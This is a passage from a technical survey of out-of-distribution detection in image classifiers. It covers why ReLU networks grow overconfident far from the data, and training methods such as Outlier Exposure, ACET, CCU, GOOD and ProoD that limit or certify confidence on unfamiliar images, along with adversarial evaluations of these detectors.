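The 20.0 for the ordinary extra class is an average over five training runs with an error of ±20, which is what one complete failure in five runs would produce. In a second test, Rashid and colleagues moved noise images a long way in random directions. On MNIST, the ordinary extra class accepted 99.9% of these images, and PreLoad accepted none.

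On realistic images, PreLoad was about as good as the ordinary extra class. So the squared features provide the guarantee, while the good results on realistic images probably come from training on unrelated images. Good results on far-away noise do not imply good results on realistic images, since DDU was perfect on far-away noise but much worse than PreLoad on everything else.

The ray argument can also help guarantee low confidence. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), on predicting how single cells respond to interventions, applies it to a model that measures its evidence by the density of the features. Once the ray enters its last region, the features move in a straight line and their density falls to zero, provided the rows of the region's matrix are linearly independent and the density has bounded derivatives.

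### GELU, layer normalisation and transformers

Many current networks, including most transformers, have replaced plain ReLU, often with GELU, which multiplies a value $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $x$. Hein and colleagues' proof does not cover GELU networks, because GELU is a smooth curve and the logits are not exactly affine in any region. A related theorem by Keyulu Xu and colleagues states that the output of a ReLU network approaches a linear function along any direction from the origin, but Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exactness at Inference* that this result does not automatically carry over to smooth activations. A GELU unit grows on one side and flattens to zero on the other, so one might expect a network of such units to level off in one direction.

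Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units to reproduce $x^2$ between −3 and 3, and its output kept growing on both sides of that range. The 34 units with positive input weights grew to the right, and the 30 with negative weights grew to the left. In 14 of 15 further networks of various sizes, the output also grew without limit in both directions. The output of a network with sigmoid units, which are bounded, levelled off.

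These were regression networks with a single input, so the experiment did not measure confidence. But a GELU unit behaves almost exactly like a ReLU unit at large values, so the logits of a GELU classifier should also approach straight lines along a ray. The last step of the proof should therefore still work without normalisation.

Normalisation changes this more than the activation does. Layer normalisation, which transformers use, subtracts the average of a layer's values for each input and divides by their standard deviation. Scaling the values by 1,000 therefore does not change the result. Rashid and colleagues note that this keeps the logits bounded, so the confidence cannot tend to 100%. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, uses averages stored from training and does not keep the logits bounded.

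Bounded logits can still be large. In the example, normalising the two features turns them into 1 and −1 for every positive $x$. If the last layer leaves them unchanged, the confidence is 0.88 at any distance. If it multiplies them by 5, the confidence rises to 0.99995, even right next to the boundary.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a related result for regression with infinitely wide networks trained to convergence on a squared-error loss. A single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every input, while without one the expected output grows without limit for some training sets. The bound depends on the training procedure, because other weights that fit the training data equally well can make the output of a network with layer normalisation arbitrarily large. They also caution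 that a bounded prediction need not be correct.

In a 2023 study that Rocha and colleagues discuss, Katie Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets with shifted inputs. As the inputs became less familiar, the networks' predictions tended towards a constant close to the best single answer for the whole training set. For a classifier trained on equally common classes, that answer is the uniform distribution, which has minimum confidence, whereas the theorem has confidence rising. Both results can hold for one network because the theorem concerns only the limit. The network's confidence may fall on moderately unfamiliar images and rise to 100% once the inputs are far beyond the range of valid pixel values.

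## Training classifiers to be unsure: ACET and CCU

The theorem about ReLU networks concerns inputs far outside the range of real images. Inside that range, training can still change how confident a network is. Hein and colleagues therefore trained the network both to classify the training images correctly and to give every class the same probability on images that belong to none of the classes.

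### Uniform probabilities on noise

The simplest version, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), uses noise as the unfamiliar images and minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \;+\; \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{k}\,\log p_k(z)\right]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss over the $N$ training images. The second is the logarithm of the network's confidence, averaged over noise images $z$. With three classes, a confidence of 84% on a noise image contributes −0.17. The lowest possible value is log(1/3) ≈ −1.10, which the network reaches only if it assigns all three classes equal probability. Hein and colleagues set the weight $\kappa$ to 1 and filled half of each training batch with noise.

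They made half of the noise images by shuffling the pixels of training images and drew the other half at random. They then blurred every image, so that neighbouring pixels had similar values, and stretched the contrast back to the full range. On new noise of this kind, CEDA lowered the average confidence of a CIFAR-10 network from 82.5% to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes.

### Outlier Exposure: natural images instead of noise

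At about the same time, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, proposed nearly the same training with photographs. Their loss on an unfamiliar image $z$ is the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution:

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(z)$$

This loss is also smallest when all $K$ classes are equally likely. It depends on the probability of every class, so it also penalises a network for ruling one class out, while CEDA's loss depends only on the probability of the most likely class. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) report in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* that the difference between the two losses is usually minor in practice.

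The choice of images matters more. Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, which Torralba, Fergus and Freeman gathered from the internet by searching for 75,062 English nouns (*80 million tiny images*). Its images are 32 × 32, like those in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's images come from this collection, so Hendrycks and colleagues first removed the CIFAR images. They then trained an ordinary network for ten more epochs (passes through the CIFAR-10 training set) with the extra loss at a weight of 0.5.

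They tested the network on eight kinds of image that were not in its training data. Their false positive rate is the share of in-distribution images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, which reverses the roles in the usual definition. For CIFAR-10, the average rate fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, and the rate for unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100 fell from 43.5% to 28.0%.

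When Hendrycks and colleagues used training images with added noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting other unfamiliar images. The variety of the outliers also mattered, as a CIFAR-100 classifier that saw only CIFAR-10 images as outliers hardly improved. Even with the tiny images, the AUROC of the CIFAR-100 classifier against CIFAR-10 images only rose from 0.754 to 0.757.

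### ACET: the worst case around each noise image

CEDA lowers the network's confidence at the noise images it samples, but the network can still make very confident predictions close by. Hein and colleagues searched for these by running PGD from each noise image to raise the network's confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. The CEDA network's average confidence on the resulting images was 98.5%.

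Adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET) includes this search in the training. It replaces the second term of CEDA with the worst case in a ball around each noise image:

$$\kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\max_{k}\,\log p_k(u)\right]$$

The budget $\varepsilon$ of 0.3 is about 77 of the 255 brightness steps, nearly ten times the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training on photographs could not use such a large budget, because the changes might destroy the object in the picture. Noise contains no object, and the altered noise images that Hein and colleagues show still look nothing like the training images. During training they ran PGD for 40 steps of 0.0075, just enough to reach the edge of the ball, and the test attack used 200 steps.

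The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. Except in the last row, each number is the average confidence on one kind of image.

| Images | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Adversarially changed noise | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
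| Adversarial examples from test images | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.633 |
| Test error | 8.87% | 8.87% | 8.44% |

ACET fixed the overconfidence on noise that it was trained to fix, without making the network less accurate. It also helped on house numbers, which neither method had seen in training. Neither method made a difference on CIFAR-100 images, where the AUROC stayed at about 0.85. Hein and colleagues explain that confidence is harder to lower on unfamiliar images whose structure resembles that of the training images. A network can satisfy the extra loss by learning to recognise noise, which does not help it tell a CIFAR-10 dog from a CIFAR-100 chimpanzee.

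Hein and colleagues did not expect the lower confidence on adversarial examples, since ACET does not train on them. This effect has little practical value on CIFAR-10, where confidence separated adversarial examples from real images with an AUROC of only 0.51. On MNIST, CEDA was already enough for the changed noise, where its average confidence was 10.2%, compared with 16.2% for ACET.

### Why ACET gives no guarantee

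An ACET network is still a ReLU network, so the theorem applies to it. In Hein and colleagues' scaling test, ACET raised the median factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8.1 to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 and from 28.1 to 49.8 on SVHN. On CIFAR-100 the factor stayed at 9.9. On MNIST it reached $3 \times 10^{15}$, which is still finite.

On SVHN, the ACET network also failed within the pixel range. After Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled noise to valid pixel values, it was still more than 95% confident on 50.2% of the images. The share was 3.4% on CIFAR-10 and zero on MNIST and CIFAR-100.

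Even inside the balls that ACET trains on, the low confidence observed is not guaranteed, because PGD can miss the most confident image in a ball, just as it can miss an adversarial example near a photograph. A guarantee needs an upper bound on confidence that holds for every image in the ball, and ACET does not provide one.

### CCU: mixing the network with a uniform answer

In 2019 the group changed the model itself. Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, combined the network with two density models, which estimate how typical an input is of the training images and of unfamiliar images. They called the method Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). If $q_y(x)$ is the network's softmax probability for class $y$, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the two densities, the probability that CCU reports is

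$$p_y(x) = \frac{q_y(x)\,p_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{\lambda}{K}\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x) + \lambda\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

This is a weighted average of the network's probabilities and the uniform probability $1/K$. $\lambda$ is the assumed ratio of unfamiliar to familiar inputs, which Meinke and Hein set to 1. CCU gives nearly the same probabilities as the network where $p_{\text{in}}$ is much larger than $p_{\text{out}}$, and gives every class a probability close to $1/K$ where $p_{\text{out}}$ is much larger. The predicted class never changes, because the uniform part adds the same amount to every class.

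Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians, which are bell-shaped functions that fall off with distance from a centre. More powerful models of images exist, but nobody can control their densities far from the data, and some are unreliable even on ordinary photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues found that one such model, trained on CIFAR-10, gave house numbers higher typicality scores than CIFAR-10 images, with an AUROC of only 0.16. Meinke and Hein also replaced Euclidean distance, which compares images badly, with a distance that gives more weight to differences in directions along which the training images vary little.

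They trained the network and the densities together, using Tiny Images as the unfamiliar data. Two terms of the objective work as in Outlier Exposure, but act on the mixed probabilities. Two more fit the densities to the training images and Tiny Images.

### Why the wider Gaussians win far away

CCU's guarantee requires every Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$ to be wider than every Gaussian in $p_{\text{in}}$. Training alone does not ensure this, so after each step Meinke and Hein widen any Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$ that is less than twice as wide as the widest one in $p_{\text{in}}$.

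Suppose inputs are single numbers and each density is one Gaussian centred at 0, with a width (standard deviation) of 1 for $p_{\text{in}}$ and 2 for $p_{\text{out}}$. At distance $d$ from the centre, their ratio is

$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{out}}} = 2\,e^{-d^2/2 + d^2/8} = 2\,e^{-0.375\,d^2}$$

Both densities shrink with distance, but the narrower one shrinks much faster. With ten classes and a network that is 100% confident everywhere, CCU's confidence is 70% at the centre, 38% at a distance of 2 and 10.4% at a distance of 4. The network's logits may grow without limit, but its probability cannot exceed 1, and the weight on that probability goes to zero. If the Gaussian of $p_{\text{in}}$ were the wider one, the ratio of $p_{\text{in}}$ to $p_{\text{out}}$ would grow with distance, and CCU would give the network's prediction the most weight far from the training data.

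The 70% at the centre is specific to the one-dimensional example. In $D$ dimensions, the factor of 2 in front becomes $2^D$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the weight on the network's answer near the centre would therefore be almost exactly 1.

Meinke and Hein prove that CCU's guarantee holds for any underlying classifier, including a ReLU network. They give an explicit distance from the training data beyond which no class has a probability above $(1+\epsilon)/K$, and the probabilities approach uniform as the distance grows.

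### A bound for every image in a ball

The same argument gives a certificate around a single input $x_0$. Since $q_y(x)$ is at most 1, the confidence depends only on the ratio of the two densities and rises with it. An upper bound $b$ on that ratio throughout the ball of radius $R$ around $x_0$ therefore limits the confidence everywhere in the ball:

$$\max_{d(x,x_0)\le R} p_y(x) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1 + K\,b/\lambda}{1 + b/\lambda}$$

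With 10 classes and $b/\lambda = 0.01$, this is 0.1 × 1.1/1.01, so the confidence is at most 0.109 anywhere in the ball.

Computing $b$ needs only the distances from $x_0$ to the Gaussian centres. A point in the ball can be at most $R$ closer to a centre than $x_0$ is, and at most $R$ further away. For the $k$-th Gaussian in $p_{\text{in}}$, with height $\alpha_k$ and width $\sigma_k$, let $r_k$ be the distance from its centre to $x_0$ minus $R$, or 0 if that is negative. For the $l$-th Gaussian in $p_{\text{out}}$, with height $\beta_l$ and width $\theta_l$, let $s_l$ be the distance from its centre to $x_0$ plus $R$. The bound is then

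$$b = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{-r_k^2/(2\sigma_k^2)}}{\sum_l \beta_l\, e^{-s_l^2/(2\theta_l^2)}}$$

The numerator is the largest value that $p_{\text{in}}$ could have in the ball, and the denominator is the smallest value that $p_{\text{out}}$ could have there. In the one-dimensional example with $x_0 = 6$ and $R = 1$, the formula evaluates $p_{\text{in}}$ at 5 and $p_{\text{out}}$ at 7, which gives an upper bound of 10.3% on the confidence. The true maximum is 10.02%, at 5. The bound is higher because no single input can be at both ends of the ball.

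A user can also fix a maximum confidence and look for the largest ball over which the bound guarantees it. Meinke and Hein set the maximum at 1.1 times the uniform value, or 11% with ten classes.

### Other detectors inside the certified balls

To see whether such a certificate matters, Meinke and Hein drew 200 images of uniform noise and computed the certified ball around each. They attacked ten methods inside these balls with PGD, using 500 steps and 50 random starts, to find the image that each method scored as most familiar. They counted an attack as successful if this image scored as more familiar than the median test image.

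The table shows nine of the methods on CIFAR-10.

| Method | AUROC, noise as drawn | AUROC, worst image in the ball | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.968 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Monte Carlo dropout (repeated runs with units switched off at random) | 0.810 | 0.239 | 90.5% |
| Deep ensemble (average of five networks) | 0.966 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Training on outliers from an image generator | 0.730 | 0.253 | 100% |
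| ODIN (temperature scaling and a small change to the input) | 0.988 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Mahalanobis (distance to each class in the network's features) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 100% |
| Outlier Exposure | 0.988 | 0.000 | 100% |
| ACET, trained around tiny images | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0% |
| CCU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0% |

Several methods separated plain noise from CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, but ranked nearly every noise image above nearly every real photograph once the noise was attacked. An evaluation on unattacked noise alone would have missed this. ACET held up well, although the attack still succeeded on 3.0% of the noise images on SVHN and 3.5% on CIFAR-100.

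The test favours CCU, because Meinke and Hein chose the regions in which CCU has a guarantee. Their distance also makes the balls large, and some images the attacks found are quite far from the original noise. None of the balls contained a training or test image, so a detector has no good reason to be confident there, though the balls could still contain other meaningful pictures.

ACET's result also depended on the training images. When Meinke and Hein trained it around uniform noise with the original budget of 0.3, the attack succeeded on 64.5% of the images on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on CIFAR-100. They explain that the $\ell_\infty$ balls used in training overlap little with the certified balls, which have a different shape. An attacker can therefore search outside the region that ACET was trained to protect.

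### The cost of CCU and its limits near the data

On ordinary OOD test sets, CCU did about as well as Outlier Exposure. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 0.942 for CCU and 0.953 for Outlier Exposure, compared with 0.873 for the ordinary network and 0.869 for ACET. Training on tiny images therefore seems to produce the good detection of realistic images, while the Gaussians add the guarantee.

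Meinke and Hein's claim that CCU loses no test accuracy is roughly true on CIFAR-10, where the error rose from 5.6% to 5.8%, but not on CIFAR-100, where it rose from 23.3% to 25.9%. CCU's confidence was also below 11% on 529 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, so it treated about one real image in twenty as unfamiliar.

The guarantee stops being useful for images that resemble the training data. Bitterwolf and colleagues show this with a CIFAR-100 photograph of a chimpanzee. A CIFAR-10 network trained with Outlier Exposure correctly gives the photograph low confidence. But after an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 0.01, or 2.5 brightness steps, the networks trained with Outlier Exposure and CCU are both overconfident.

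The formula for CCU suggests why. Two mixtures of 100 Gaussians over pixel values can separate noise from photographs but can hardly separate chimpanzees from dogs. If $p_{\text{in}}$ is much larger than $p_{\text{out}}$ for a chimpanzee image, CCU outputs the network's answer and is therefore vulnerable to the same small changes. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found that CCU's certificates are weak for $\ell_\infty$ changes, the threat model that most robustness research uses.

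### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

At the end of June 2020 the creators of 80 Million Tiny Images took the collection offline. An audit had found racist and sexist labels, including nearly 2,000 images labelled with a racial slur, and VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reports that it also contained photographs taken up women's skirts without consent. The creators had automatically copied the nouns used as labels from WordNet, a database of English words. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), they said there were too many images, and they were too small, to check reliably by hand. They asked researchers to delete their copies and said the collection would not return, according to Silicon Republic's *80m images used to train AI pulled*.

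Outlier Exposure, CCU and the stronger version of ACET all used the collection for their CIFAR experiments, so nobody can repeat those experiments exactly without using data that its creators have asked people to delete. Bitterwolf and colleagues also noticed that the collection still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after they filtered out the CIFAR images, so the training sometimes taught the network to be unsure about real dogs or lorries. A much smaller, hand-checked collection could probably replace it, since Hendrycks and colleagues lost almost no detection performance when they used only 50,000 of the images.

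## Guarantees around individual images: GOOD and ProoD

CCU's certificates are useful for noise but not for photographs that resemble the training images, such as the chimpanzee shown to a CIFAR-10 network. The photograph still shows a chimpanzee after every pixel value changes by 2.5 brightness steps, so no such change should make the classifier confident that it sees a dog. To guarantee this, Bitterwolf and colleagues developed GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection), which trains the network so that they can prove an upper limit on its confidence over the whole $\ell_\infty$ ball around an unrelated image.

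### Interval bound propagation

The proof uses interval bound propagation (IBP). At a budget of $\varepsilon$, a pixel value $x$ becomes the interval from $x - \varepsilon$ to $x + \varepsilon$, cut off at 0 and 1. IBP then works layer by layer, computing an interval for every neuron that is certain to contain its value.

Suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1, its first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and its second lies between 0.1 and 0.3. Its output is largest when the first input is as large as possible and the second as small as possible, which gives 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. It is smallest when the first is as small as possible and the second as large as possible, which gives 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. ReLU leaves both bounds unchanged because they are positive.

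For a whole layer, let $W_+$ contain the positive weights and $W_-$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. With lower bounds $\underline{x}$ and upper bounds $\overline{x}$ on the inputs, the new bounds are

$$\overline{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_+\overline{x} + W_-\underline{x} + b), \qquad \underline{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_+\underline{x} + W_-\overline{x} + b)$$

The bounds are exact for a single neuron but become loose with depth, because each layer treats its inputs as if they could vary independently. If a second neuron has the same weights and inputs as the first, and a neuron in the next layer subtracts one output from the other, the true result is always 0. But IBP uses only the range of each output, 0.5 to 1.1, so it returns the interval from −0.6 to 0.6.

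The intervals also widen. In the example, two inputs with intervals 0.2 wide produce an output interval 0.6 wide. If every layer tripled the width, a pixel interval of 0.02 would be 131 wide after eight layers. For an ordinary network, IBP can prove only that the confidence is at most 100%. The network has to learn weights that keep the intervals narrow, so Bitterwolf and colleagues put the bound into the training loss.

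### The training objective of GOOD

The confidence depends only on differences between logits. Let $D_{kl}$ be an upper bound on $f_k - f_l$ over the whole ball, with $D_{kk} = 0$. Then

$$p_k \le \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-D_{kl}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence is at most 23%. If the limit is 5, the confidence could reach 94%.

To compute $D_{kl}$, Bitterwolf and colleagues subtract the weights of class $l$ from those of class $k$ before applying the intervals. Two logits with identical weights then differ by exactly 0, so the artificial ±0.6 from the earlier example does not arise in the last layer.

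Minimising the confidence bound directly caused numerical problems, because early in training the $D_{kl}$ are enormous. GOOD therefore takes the largest of them, $m$, and minimises

$$\log\left(\frac{m^2}{2} + 1\right)$$

The logarithm keeps the loss from growing too large when $m$ is large, so at $m = 1{,}000$ it is only about 13. When $m$ is small, the loss is close to $m^2/2$ and still pushes the bound towards zero. The full objective is the usual cross-entropy loss on the training images plus the average of this loss over unrelated images, which come from 80 Million Tiny Images, as in Outlier Exposure.

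When Bitterwolf and colleagues added the new loss at full strength from the start, the network collapsed to predicting a uniform distribution over the classes for every image and did not recover. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, they started from a network trained with CEDA, gradually raised the budget and the loss weight, and trained for 900 epochs.

### Leaving out the hardest unrelated images

Some of the Tiny Images show CIFAR-10 classes, so a network can guarantee low confidence on every Tiny Image only by also lowering its confidence on real CIFAR-10 images.

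Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train for the guarantee on only part of each batch. They sort the unrelated images by their loss over the ball and apply that loss only to the images where it is lowest. For the rest, they lower the confidence on the unchanged image alone. GOOD60 applies the loss over the ball to 60% of the unrelated images, or 76 in a batch of 128. GOOD100 applies it to all of them, and GOOD0 is close to Outlier Exposure.

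They measured three AUROCs. The clean AUROC uses unchanged images. For the attacked AUROC, an attack raises the confidence on each OOD image as far as it can within the ball. The guaranteed AUROC uses the proven upper bound on each OOD image's confidence as its score. In the earlier example, the four in-distribution images had scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60 and the two OOD images had scores of 0.95 and 0.50, which gave a clean AUROC of 0.75. If an attack raises the OOD scores to 0.98 and 0.80, the AUROC falls to 0.50. If the proven bounds are 0.995 and 0.92, the guaranteed AUROC is 0.25. The true worst-case AUROC lies between 0.25 and 0.50.

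The table shows CIFAR-10 networks with CIFAR-100 as the OOD images and a budget of 0.01.

| Training | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 0.924 | 0.110 | 0 |
| ACET | 89.3% | 0.907 | 0.745 | 0 |
| GOOD0 | 89.8% | 0.929 | 0.225 | 0 |
| GOOD40 | 89.5% | 0.896 | 0.382 | 0.248 |
| GOOD80 | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
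| GOOD100 | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

A larger share gives a stronger guarantee but worsens detection of unchanged images. Bitterwolf and colleagues considered GOOD80 the best compromise. It guarantees a confidence below 22.7% throughout the ball around the chimpanzee photograph, but that image is a favourable case. Over all CIFAR-100 test images, GOOD80's proven bound on the confidence averages 64.4%, while its actual confidence on CIFAR-10 images averages 64.1%. The two distributions overlap almost completely, which is why the guaranteed AUROC is so low.

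The guarantees were much better where the two kinds of image differ more. On house numbers (SVHN), with a budget of 0.03, GOOD100 reached 96.3% accuracy and a guaranteed AUROC of 0.973 against CIFAR-100. On MNIST, GOOD100 averaged 27% confidence on handwritten letters, which it had not seen in training, compared with 91.5% for an ordinary network. But its guaranteed AUROC against letters was only 0.033 at the MNIST budget of 0.3.

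The loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes more from the architecture than from the training. Ordinary training of the same network also gave 90.1%, about five points below a standard ResNet-18. IBP needs a shallow network, and Bitterwolf and colleagues used eight layers without normalisation. They point out that certified robustness on the training classes lowers accuracy far more, since an IBP network trained for this reached only 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255.

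### ProoD: a certified discriminator beside an ordinary classifier

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, removed the restriction on the architecture by giving the proof to a separate network. Their method, ProoD, keeps CCU's mixture of the classifier's answer and the uniform answer, but replaces the two densities with a small discriminator. This network estimates the probability $d(x)$ that the image belongs to the task. With $q_y(x)$ as the classifier's probability for class $y$, the model reports

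$$p_y(x) = q_y(x)\,d(x) + \frac{1 - d(x)}{K}$$

Since $q_y$ is at most 1, a bound on the discriminator also bounds the confidence:

$$\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} p_y(x') \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} d(x') + \frac{1}{K}$$

With ten classes, if IBP gives an upper bound of 0.2 on $d$ in the ball, the confidence there is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. The bound does not depend on the classifier, so the classifier can be any network. Meinke and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for larger images.

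The discriminator computes one logit $g(x)$ and turns it into a probability, $d = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. Its training loss uses $d$ itself on the $N$ training images $x_r$ and the IBP upper bound $\bar d$ on the $M$ unrelated images $z_s$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r}\log d(x_r) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{s}\log\bigl(1-\bar d(z_s)\bigr)$$

GOOD has to bound the differences between all pairs of classes, while ProoD needs only one bound per image, so its training was much more stable. When Meinke and colleagues tried GOOD's published code on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%. ProoD's CIFAR discriminator has five layers and is 11 MB, compared with 135 MB for a GOOD network.

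On its own, the discriminator is a poor detector, with a clean AUROC of 0.629 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the classifier, which Meinke and colleagues train with Outlier Exposure, already has low confidence on most unchanged OOD images. The discriminator matters when an attacker has raised the classifier's confidence, because it limits how much weight that confidence receives.

### The offset

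The loss treats in-distribution images and worst-case unrelated images as equally common. The discriminator therefore tends to give low probabilities even to in-distribution images, which hurts ordinary detection. Meinke and colleagues correct this by adding a constant $\Delta$ to $g$ after training the discriminator and before training the classifier. This multiplies the odds $d/(1-d)$ by $e^{\Delta}$, which is about 20 for $\Delta = 3$, as if in-distribution images were 20 times as common as unrelated ones.

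Suppose the discriminator gives a real image $d = 0.6$, $d$ is provably at most 0.2 in a ball around an OOD image, and the classifier is 80% confident on the real image. Without an offset, the model's confidence is 0.52 on the real image and at most 0.28 in the ball, so no attack there can reverse their order. With $\Delta = 3$, the values of $d$ rise to 0.97 and 0.83. The confidence on the real image rises to 0.78, but the bound for the OOD image rises to 0.85, so their order is no longer guaranteed.

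Meinke and colleagues tested offsets $\Delta$ from 0 to 6 on unrelated images from the same source as the unrelated images used in training. Among the offsets that detected these images better than Outlier Exposure, they chose the one with the highest guaranteed AUROC. They did not learn $\Delta$ during training, because training would have made it large to raise confidence on real images, and the guarantee would have been lost.

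### Low confidence far away

ProoD also avoids the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for ReLU networks. Meinke and colleagues force every weight in the discriminator's last layer to be negative. Far out along a ray from the origin, the discriminator is in its final linear region, where each unit in the last hidden layer changes at a constant rate. ReLU units cannot go below zero, so each one must either stay constant or grow. If at least one grows, its negative weight makes $g$ tend to minus infinity. Then $d$ tends to 0 and every class probability tends to $1/K$, regardless of the classifier's output.

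The theorem fails in directions where no unit grows. Meinke and colleagues found no such direction in any case they checked. They also used gradient steps from 100 starting points to search for directions that would keep $d$ high, but $d$ fell to 0 along every resulting direction.

### Results on CIFAR and restricted ImageNet

The table compares the methods at a budget of 0.01. Restricted ImageNet contains the ImageNet photographs of nine types of animal, and Meinke and colleagues used the rest of ImageNet as unrelated training images.

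| Trained on | OOD images | Method | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 94.91% | 0.911 | 0.009 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GOOD80 | 87.39% | 0.767 | 0.571 | 0.471 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 94.99% | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | GOOD80 | 87.39% | 0.908 | 0.768 | 0.434 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | ProoD | 94.99% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
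| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 77.25% | 0.774 | 0.002 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 77.16% | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | Outlier Exposure | 97.10% | 0.969 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | ProoD | 97.25% | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | ProoD | 97.25% | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

ProoD's accuracy and clean detection are close to those of Outlier Exposure, so the "almost for free" in the title is fair. GOOD80's accuracy is lower here than in its own paper because Meinke and colleagues retrained it on OpenImages, another image collection, after Tiny Images was withdrawn. The change also made the task harder. Outlier Exposure's clean AUROC between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 fell from 0.961 with Tiny Images to 0.911 with OpenImages.

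GOOD80 seems more robust than ProoD under attack, but its attacked AUROC is less reliable. In the main comparison, ProoD's attacked and guaranteed AUROCs never differ by more than 0.014, so its true worst case is known almost exactly, whereas GOOD80's differ by up to 0.33. For the original GOOD80 network, Meinke and colleagues' attack left an AUROC of 0.639 against CIFAR-100, but Bitterwolf and colleagues had already reduced it to 0.482, perhaps because they also transferred attacked images between models.

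A user can also attach the discriminator to an existing classifier without retraining the classifier. On restricted ImageNet, this lowered the guaranteed AUROC for flowers from 0.575 to 0.501 and left the clean AUROC unchanged.

### Two earlier defences that failed

Meinke and colleagues also broke two defences that had no certificates, ACET, from Hein's own group, and ATOM, by Jiefeng Chen and colleagues. ATOM trains on attacked unrelated images and picks the most informative ones from a large pool. Chen's team had trained networks with both methods for a budget of 8/255 and reported nearly perfect detection under attack.

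Such networks are hard to attack because training makes them flat around unrelated images. If every unit in some layer is negative before the ReLU, the gradient is exactly zero and PGD cannot move. Meinke and colleagues therefore started their attacks from several points in each ball, including a version of the image with its contrast reduced as far as the budget allowed. They combined Square Attack with Auto-PGD, a PGD variant that undoes unsuccessful steps.

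With an attack budget of 0.01, less than a third of the training budget, ATOM's and ACET's CIFAR-100 networks both had an AUROC of 0.002 against CIFAR-10 images. ATOM's CIFAR-10 network had 0.144 against CIFAR-100. Only ACET's CIFAR-10 network stayed fairly robust, with 0.805, though its accuracy was four points below that of Outlier Exposure. When Meinke and colleagues retrained both methods, the results were erratic. On CIFAR-100, ATOM reached an AUROC of 0.503 under attack but only 68.3% accuracy.

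### How weak the guarantees are

Random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5, which no attack can lower. ProoD's guarantee for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is below 0.5, and its guarantees on CIFAR-100 are far below 0.5. These guarantees are still much better than what Outlier Exposure achieves under attack, but only the restricted ImageNet figures and some of the CIFAR-10 ones exceed 0.5.

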